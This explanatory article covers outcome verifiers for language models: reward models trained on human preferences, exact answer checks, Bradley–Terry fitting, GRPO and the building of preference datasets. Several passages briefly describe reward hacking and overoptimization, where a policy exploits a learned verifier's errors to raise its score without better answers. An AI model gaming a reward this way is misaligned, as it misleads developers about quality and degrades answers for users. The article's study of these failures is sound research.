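# Learning outcome verifiers from human preferences, and how they compare with exact correctness checks

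## Reward models, verifiers and exact checks

An outcome verifier is anything that takes a question and a complete answer and returns a score or verdict on the answer as a whole. Developers of large language models use outcome verifiers to pick the best of several answers from a model, and to train the model to write more answers that score well. If a verifier gives a wrong answer a high score, developers may select that answer or train the model to write more like it.

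Some outcome verifiers are ordinary programs, and others are trained models. A common way to train a verifier model is to show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit the model to predict their choices. Such a model can score answers on almost any subject, but it is less clear whether its scores track correctness.

### One problem, judged three ways

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, together with an early kind of learned verifier. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 96 cookies, so the answer is 6 per person.

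Suppose a language model is given a question, called the prompt, and writes two answers. The first is one line of arithmetic that ends in 6, with no explanation. The second explains every step in full sentences, but it mistakes a dozen for ten and ends in 5. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Each run of the model draws one answer from this distribution.

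A person reads both answers and labels the one they prefer. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. A careful reader picks the first answer, but a hurried reader may well pick the second because it looks like it took more effort. The label records the choice, but not the reason for it or whether either answer was correct. If both had been wrong, the reader would probably still have picked one.

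A reward model gives each answer a score, say 1.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Scores are usually related to preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Here the difference is 0.5, so a judge is predicted to prefer the first answer about 62% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this prediction. Because only the difference matters, no point on the scale separates right answers from wrong ones.

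An exact check is a program that grades answers by fixed rules. For Beth's cookies, it extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Only the final number counts, so an answer that reached 6 through two mistakes that cancel out would also get a 1. For computer code, the exact check is usually a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs. For formal mathematics, it is a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of a logical system.

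### What an exact check leaves out

An exact check applies its rules without exception, but those rules may only partly capture whether an answer is correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that could not change their meaning, then ran four answer checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It accepted an expression, for example, but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Another accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so every off-by-one answer passed once the key reached that size.

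A learned judge can be more accurate than a rule-based checker. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gathered 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and o3, a language model from OpenAI, disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. Two conditions favoured o3. The answers were objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, which are hard to compare by rule, and o3 was given the reference answer. A reward model fitted to preferences normally has no reference answer.

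For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a verifier is given 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, and accepts 36 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. Of the 42 answers it accepts, one in seven is wrong. On harder problems, where only 5 answers in 100 are correct, the same two rates would leave about two thirds of the accepted answers wrong. A low false positive rate is therefore less reassuring when the policy is weaker.

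A reward model has no false positive or false negative rate until someone chooses a cut-off score for acceptance. Someone also has to decide what "correct" covers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right number, accepting a right number reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### Selecting answers and training on them

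The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. For arithmetic, best-of-n needs a learned verifier, because an exact check requires the correct answer, and anyone who has that doesn't need to search for it. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 answers per problem and returned the one their verifier ranked first, which helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with more samples up to about 400, then fell. They attribute the fall to a wider search finding more wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

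Training changes the policy itself. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its score minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

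$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

GRPO raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, and it caps the size of each adjustment. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second large model to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the cookie problem and an exact check marks 4 of them correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes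 no errors. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an answer that still reaches 6 becomes more likely, as does the rest of the answer.

A reward model's scores can be used in the same formula. They have no fixed zero, but subtracting the mean removes any constant offset. Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems. If a reward model scores four wrong answers at 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the standard deviation is so small that the top answer gets an advantage of 1.34. Training then pushes the policy towards a wrong answer about as hard as it would push towards a right one in a group of right and wrong answers. An exact check would score all four answers at zero and leave the policy unchanged.

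Most versions of the training loop also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The algorithm maximizes the expected score minus a coefficient, β, times that divergence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to reduce overoptimization, in which further training keeps raising the score while true quality levels off or falls. The penalty limits how much the policy can change to exploit the verifier's errors, but it doesn't correct them, and it helps little if the policy already makes the mistake that the verifier rewards.

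The penalty's weight, β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained drift only within each 400-step stretch. Many implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

### Human comparisons and marked answers

Learned verifiers have two origins. The older line began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The researchers chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores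 in some domains. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the agent trained against its scores. New comparisons came in throughout training, which kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Contractors needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for a first round of training, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A reward model fitted to these rankings supplied the score for reinforcement learning, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On the researchers' test prompts, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of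 the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is no answer key and preferences are natural to collect.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on correctness labels instead of human preferences. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. The verifier was therefore a learned approximation of an exact check, for use on new problems without an answer key. Researchers later called such a model an outcome reward model, but Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that they use the term in several ways. The difference in training data matters more than the name, because preferences reflect correctness only to the extent that it influenced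 people's choices, whereas these labels record it directly, as far as the final answer reveals it.

### Programs in place of reward models

For problems with an answer key, developers could also drop the learned score and train against a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, the function extracted the last number and compared it with the key. Adding a reward model's score to the check gave noisier results than the check alone. Overoptimization still occurred with RLVR. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy drifted further from its starting point, and its average score across a broad set of tests usually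 fell.

DeepSeek-AI took the idea much further with its model R1-Zero, which it trained on mathematics and programming problems. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked box so that it could be checked. Programs were checked with a compiler and test cases, which can miss errors they don't cover. A second rule-based reward, for correct formatting, carried the same weight. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers left learned reward models out of this training because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs and because retraining them was costly.

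For general requests, the full DeepSeek-R1 still used a reward model for helpfulness, fitted to 66,000 preference pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. Training used the preference score only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, treat RLVR as a complement to RLHF because a checker needs something it can check and usually captures a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

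Many questions fall between those two cases. They have right and wrong answers, but either no program can tell them apart or nobody has written one. For these, a developer might train a reward model on human preferences and hope that it identifies the correct answers. In Beth's case, the model would have to score the curt 6 above the well-explained 5, and keep doing so after training has moved the policy towards answers that score highly. A recurring question in research on learned verifiers is how well a model fitted to preferences can do this.

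## Collecting comparisons that carry information about correctness

A reward model can learn to score Beth's curt but correct 6 above the well-explained but wrong 5 only if its training labels favour the correct answer in similar cases. Developers settle much of this before training by choosing the prompts, the two answers in each pair, the judges, and the time, tools and instructions those judges get.

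The choice of prompts limits how much comparisons can teach a model about correctness. A request for a poem has no correct answer, so labels on poems can't help. The source of the prompts matters too. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three public forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then tested it on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model picked the correct answer 62.1% of the time after training on Stack Exchange, a group of specialist question-and-answer sites, compared with 59.4% for Reddit and 57.7% for Quora. Guessing would give 50%. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone worked about as well as training on pairs from the whole group. The forums differ in both their voters and their questions, so it isn't clear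 which mattered more.

### Which two answers to compare

Many data sets pair answers from different models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on 17 models, from 2 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and always took the two answers to a prompt from different models. A large model's answer is more likely to be correct than a small model's, but it is also likely to be more fluent and better organized, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the judge to prefer it.

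A simplified reward model shows why this matters. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, let $s$ be 1 if it is polished and 0 if not, and let the score be $w_c c + w_s s$. If the preferred answer is correct and polished and the other is neither, their scores differ by $w_c + w_s$. Weights of 2 and 0 then fit the label as well as weights of 0 and 2, since both give the judge's choice a probability of 88% under the Bradley–Terry model. But the second set of weights gives correctness no weight and would score Beth's polished 5 higher. If the two answers instead come from one model and are equally polished, but one is right and the other has a subtle slip, their scores differ by $w_c$ alone, so the reward model can fit the label only by giving weight to correctness.

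Reward models can learn shortcuts, such as favoring flattering or longer answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained mostly on pairs in which the flattering answer won. The model then failed to rank the better answer first when that answer did not flatter. In the *WorldPM* data, the longer answer usually won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs with a longer winner but only 57% of those with a shorter one. Accuracy then stayed roughly level on the pairs with a longer winner and slowly rose on the others, so most of the later learning came from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

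Mismatched pairs can also make a reward model look better than it is. RewardBench, a widely used test, included mathematics pairs with a correct solution by a person and an incorrect one by GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) partly attributes accuracies above 95% on these pairs to human solutions, which tend to be shorter and less detailed. A later test, RewardMATH, used GPT-4 to rewrite the correct solution and grouped it with nine incorrect ones from language models. Most reward models picked the correct solution at most about 30% of the time. Choosing from ten solutions is harder than choosing from two, but a model that was right 95% of the time in each of nine independent comparisons would still pick the correct solution on 63% of problems.

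Several projects take both answers in a comparison from one model. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) paired correct and incorrect Mixtral-8x7B solutions to the same mathematics problem. *ACECODER* (2025) sampled programs from the model it later trained as a reward model, and ranked them by the share of tests they passed. It left out programs that passed no tests, because many of them had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package.

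Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, collected programs that a single model wrote during reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems with verified tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. An older rule, which accepted programs with a pass rate above 80%, produced a worse reward model. This makes sense, because the older rule would label a program that passes 85% of its tests as good even though it is wrong.

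Pairs can also be too close in quality, because judges probably make more mistakes on close pairs, even though these are more useful in theory. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives a bound on the error in a reward model's estimate of the gap between two answers. The bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. This factor is 4 when $p$ is 0.5, as it is for evenly matched answers, and about 100 when $p$ is 0.99.

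To test the effect of similarity, Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model with added noise as a simulated judge, and ranked ten answers to each prompt. Reward models fitted to comparisons of the two middle answers often failed to improve best-of-n selection. Models fitted to comparisons of the best and worst answers did not have this problem. Two answers drawn at random were about as similar in score as the two middle ones, so ordinary sampling may often produce pairs that are hard to judge.

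A right answer and a subtly wrong one may look almost the same. Comparing them is very informative about correctness if the judge finds the mistake. Otherwise, the label is close to random, or worse than random if the wrong answer reads better.

### A ladder of label sources

Labels come from four main sources. Higher on the ladder, the label depends less on the judge's impression and more on evidence.

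| Source | What decides the label | Beth's cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Quick preference | The judge's first impression | The polished 5 may well win |
| Preference with written guidelines | A closer reading, with stated priorities | 6 wins if the judge redoes the sum |
| Judgement after searching or running code | Evidence that the judge gathers | 6 wins once a calculator gives 96 ÷ 16 |
| Answer key or test suite | A program's verdict | 6 wins automatically |

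People often miss errors when they compare long answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had one model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted errors into one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average. When they did choose, they picked the answer without inserted errors 76.8% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct, their accuracy was about 72%. Findeis and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive-sounding answers.

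Written guidelines help only to the extent that they put correctness first. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models. The guidelines for code also asked about comments and coding style, so annotators could still prefer a readable program with a bug.

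The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. This removes careless votes, but it can also remove careful ones. If four people prefer the polished answer and a fifth finds the error in it, the fifth person's vote may be dropped as an outlier.

One way to make comparisons reflect correctness is to rank the criteria for judging answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used language models to judge legal answers on faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness. It then chose the preferred answer by comparing these verdicts in order of priority, so that completeness couldn't outweigh correctness.

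Tools give the judge evidence it would otherwise lack. On the long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the right answer in 63% of pairs, and Findeis and colleagues raised this to 81% by adding web search. Search helped much less with a more demanding prompt that had the model write its own answer first, raising accuracy from 78% to 80%.

On the third rung, a "human preference" can become a correctness label. This happens when the instructions tell annotators to vote against an answer they like if they find that it is wrong. If they may still vote for it, the label is a preference, however good their tools. Annotators who give correctness verdicts still contribute judgment, such as deciding which claims to check and which sources to trust.

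Comparisons carry the most information about correctness when a program labels the answers, and no judge is needed. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, labels its mathematics and code answers this way. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the program gives no preference. Any gaps in the program's checks carry over to the labels. *ACECODER* used a language model to write its test cases, and many were faulty and had to be filtered out before use.

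### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the third rung on a large scale. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. More than 99% of the pairs included text written by language models.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. Language models began by noting each pair's type of task, whether the task had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed and how to judge one. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then produced what the team called gold labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult leading language models on other matters, but had to make the decision themselves.

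A language model often marked each answer to an objective prompt as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it, to save time. Liu and colleagues still count this as "human annotation" because a person made the final judgement, but the label on these prompts is mostly the model's correctness check, approved by a person.

The gold labels guided a much larger set of silver labels, which came from language models. The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

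1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they computed $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice. If $p$ was 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four when $p$ is 0.6 and one when it is 0.9. New labels therefore went mainly to the kinds of pair that the reward model got wrong.
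3. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team pooled their verdicts.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

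Human labels were a small part of the total. Each took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all.

Liu and colleagues tested which part of the human work mattered by giving the same annotators three similar batches of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models.

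Differences between the batches alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgement may be noise. The tools produced the largest gain. Part of that gain may come from knowledge the language models supplied, but filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related experiment.

More data barely helped without this curation. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs was no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. At the end of the first stage, uncurated pairs gave an average score of 72.2. Filtering by models gave 74.2 without human guidance and 79.0 with it. When the team reversed the labels on the rejected pairs and returned those pairs to the training data, the score rose to 83.0. This suggests that many of the published labels favoured the worse answer.

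### Voting on programs that run

A vote between two programs is still a preference, and not necessarily a correctness label, even when the voter has run both. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users ask for a program and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs in isolated environments and shows the results only when both have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. Users can click through the web page or game, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one model, a tie or "both bad", and can add separate verdicts on correctness, efficiency and other qualities.

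Over five months the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code was run. Many of the requests were for websites, games, diagrams or visual art. A user who prefers the better-looking of two working websites is expressing taste, even after testing both thoroughly. Voters who ran the code had better evidence than voters who only read it, but their votes still combine correctness with appearance and convenience.

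BigCodeReward is a test built from the same votes. Fifteen language models, acting as judges, had to predict whether users had preferred the first program, the second or neither. Each judged once from the code alone and once with the program's output as well, such as error logs and screenshots. Seeing the output improved overall accuracy for 13 of the 15. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best judge with output, from 58.7% to 66.2%. Gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a screenshot shows much of what users saw. Two models became less accurate, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, so some judges cannot make good use of the extra material.

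These gains measure agreement with users, who saw the programs run before voting. Some of the improvement may come from the judges assessing appearance more accurately, so the gains don't show how much better the judges became at recognizing correct code.

### Agreement and scale on objective and subjective prompts

Judges can disagree even when a question has a right answer. Liu and colleagues had people and models relabel their gold pairs under different conditions. People without language-model tools matched the gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched it on 75% and 63%, and language models with human guidance and similar gold pairs as examples matched it on 93% and 84%. The gold labels came from annotators who had used language models, which probably favours the methods that also use them.

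High agreement among judges does not guarantee accurate labels. In a sample of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among people and over 90% among language models, but language models may share the same mistakes. Raw percentages can also be misleadingly high because judges sometimes agree by chance. In the legal data, four language models agreed on correctness 94.2% of the time, but one verdict was so common that chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. In HelpSteer3-Preference, agreement corrected for chance was almost identical for general, science and code prompts, at 0.89 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers computed this after removing the pairs with the most disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how often people disagreed at first.

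Disagreement between annotators can be useful in training. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a data set with four judgements per pair and treated agreement as a sign of a strong preference. It matched the usual method with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times were not a useful signal.

The effect of adding preference data can depend on both the kind of test and the size of the model. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then measured how well each predicted the labels in other data sets. With more training data, all three got steadily better at spotting deliberate flaws in answers, such as inserted factual errors. On ordinary questions with known answers, the largest model improved across mathematics, code and general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on only some of these tests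 and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.

More data did not improve results on subjective preferences at any model size. The researchers traced part of this to style. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while crowd workers and GPT-4 still rewarded both. After correcting for style, the largest model scored better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more data still did not help, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

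Training on forum votes gave better results with scale, although nobody had checked the votes individually, whereas uncurated pairs barely improved Skywork-Reward-V2. The two projects used different measures, but the origin of the labels may also matter. Language models wrote most of the text in public preference data, and they often labeled it too. Votes on a programming or mathematics site come from people, some of whom have presumably tried the answer.

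## Fitting a verifier to the comparisons

Preference pairs contain no scores, but developers need a model that can score one answer at a time, so they have to infer scores from the choices.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. Neural networks output numbers of either sign, so developers write the strength as $p=e^r$ and have the network output the score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ leaves a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

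$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

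$$L=-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives Beth's curt but correct 6 a score of 1.2 and the polished but wrong 5 a score of 0.4, and the judge chose the 6. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the 6 is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the judge had chosen the 5, the loss would have been 1.17. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the answer the judge rejected, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Labels to which the model assigned a low probability therefore change it most, even when those labels are mistakes.

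If ten judges see the pair and seven choose the 6, the total loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 0.7, which takes a gap of 0.85. The gap between two fitted scores measures how one-sided the judges' choices are, not how badly the losing answer fails. If all ten choose the 6, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training could keep widening it indefinitely. Making only one pass through the data, which Lambert describes as the most common practice, limits this overfitting.

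### The network and a training run

The language model inside a reward model turns the text up to each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Only the list at the last token reflects the whole answer, so the new final layer outputs a weighted sum of that list as the score. The list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to a statistical survey by Liu and colleagues. If developers trained only the final layer, the fit would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. In practice they train the whole network, so training also adjusts the lists to separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

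*AceMath* describes a large training run in mathematics that used correctness labels in place of human choices. The team collected four solutions to each of about 350,000 problems from each of 14 language models. A program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched one that GPT-4o mini had written, so the reference answer could be wrong. The program also rejected some correct answers in unusual notation. To avoid these labeling errors, the team ranked the solutions with an existing reward model, then drew solutions marked correct from near the top and solutions marked incorrect from near the bottom. This raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, and it may have dropped good solutions that the existing model underrated.

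The final training set had 356,000 problems with six solutions each, some right and some wrong. Training made two passes through it, on 8 high-end processors for the 7-billion-parameter model and 256 for the 72-billion-parameter one. A problem with three right and three wrong solutions gives nine pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Scoring each solution once and reusing the scores takes six runs of the model, while handling each pair separately takes eighteen. The two methods were about equally accurate, but handling pairs separately took 3.7 times as long.

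Grouping pairs by prompt also helps with human rankings. InstructGPT's rankings gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that scattering them through the data made the reward model overfit. The developers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

Some data sets record how strongly a judge preferred an answer. Llama 2 used this information by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap. Llama 3 dropped the margin because it helped less at larger scale. Most projects keep only which answer the judge preferred.

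### Misjudging the judges, and copying them too well

A reward model can mispredict what judges prefer. It can also predict their choices perfectly and still score wrong answers above right ones.

The first problem is having too few comparisons. If 69% of all possible judges would choose Beth's 6, a single label contradicts the overall preference 31% of the time. The majority of three judges contradicts it 23% of the time, and the majority of 25 only about 2%. Training data rarely includes 25 labels for the same pair, but reward models pool evidence from similar pairs, which has much the same effect. More comparisons reduce this error, with diminishing returns.

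More comparisons don't help with the second problem. Suppose that judges value correctness at 1.0 and polish at 1.5. They then value the correct plain answer at 1.0 and the wrong polished one at 1.5, a difference of −0.5, so they choose the correct answer only 38% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit is designed to predict the judges' choices, so with unlimited comparisons it recovers exactly these values and scores the polished 5 half a point above the 6.

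Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a judge's choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in value that the judge would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the judge pays, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and the default tendency comes from a fixed bonus for each answer, Bradley–Terry scores fit the choices exactly. Each score is then the answer's true value times $\beta$, plus the bonus. The ranking of two answers reverses whenever the difference in bonus outweighs the difference in value that judges notice.

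In Beth's case, doubling the judges' attention, perhaps by giving them a calculator, would raise the value of correctness from 1.0 to 2.0. The correct answer would then win 62% of the time. Doubling the number of labels without changing how the judges work would leave its win rate at 38%.

Xing also separates two reasons why judges might split evenly. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to spot. The Bradley–Terry loss treats both cases as a small gap in quality. When attention $\beta$ is low, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, so halving attention quadruples it, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

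A Bradley–Terry fit can rank answers wrongly even when most judges are right about each pair, if a flaw is easier to notice in some pairs than in others. Suppose A, B and C are three answers, listed from best to worst. 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures, since a small gap from A to B plus a large one from B to C can't add up to a small gap from A to C. The fit that comes closest ranks B first, even though A is better.

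Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, contain more of this circular inconsistency than chance would produce. Uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes could explain it. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate true value from attention and default tendencies, so fitting a larger reward model to the same labels would not solve the problem.

### Why no score means "correct"

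The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it, and the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model could score Beth's answers at 1.2 and 0.4, score two wrong answers to a harder problem at 5.3 and 5.1, and still fit the comparisons perfectly. No cut-off would then accept the correct answer of 6 and reject both wrong answers to the harder problem. Nothing in the loss controls these constants, though using the same network weights for every prompt probably keeps them from varying so wildly.

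The constant doesn't affect best-of-n or GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer wants to reject an answer outright, or to decide whether the best of n answers is good enough to use. For these uses, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

The developer can convert scores into probabilities of correctness using a set of answers whose correctness is known. The developer scores each answer and fits two numbers, $u$ and $v$, so that $\sigma(ur+v)$ matches the share of correct answers at each score $r$. If the fit gives $u=3$ and $v=-3$, a score of 1.2 means a 65% chance of being correct and a score of 0.4 means 14%. To accept only answers with at least a 90% chance, the developer would set the cut-off at 1.73. The developer could also skip the probabilities and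 raise the cut-off until the false positive rate on the set is low enough.

Fitting two numbers takes far fewer labels than fitting a reward model, but as long as $u$ is positive, calibration cannot change the order of any two answers. A polished 5 that scored above the 6 stays above it. The labeled answers also need to resemble the ones that the verifier will judge. A curve fitted on easy problems, where most answers are correct, will overestimate the chance that an answer to a hard problem is correct. If the developer has a reference answer of known quality for each prompt, subtracting its score removes the constant.

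### Three objectives for the same two answers

Developers can also train on correctness labels from the start, in one of two ways. They can build pairs from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem and keep the Bradley–Terry loss, as *AceMath* did. Or they can drop the pairs and train the model to label each answer on its own. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the binary loss is

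$$L=-\left[z\ln\sigma(r)+(1-z)\ln(1-\sigma(r))\right]$$

The table applies all three objectives to Beth's answers. The verifier scores the 6 at 1.2 and the 5 at 0.4, but the judge wrongly preferred the 5 because it was polished.

| Objective | Label | Loss | What the score approaches with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on human choices | The judge chose the 5 | 1.17 | Value to the judges, plus an unknown constant per prompt |
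| Bradley–Terry on correctness pairs | The 6 is right and the 5 is wrong | 0.37 | Log-odds of being correct, plus an unknown constant per prompt |
| Binary | The 6 is right | 0.26 | Log-odds of being correct |
| Binary | The 5 is wrong | 0.91 | Log-odds of being correct |

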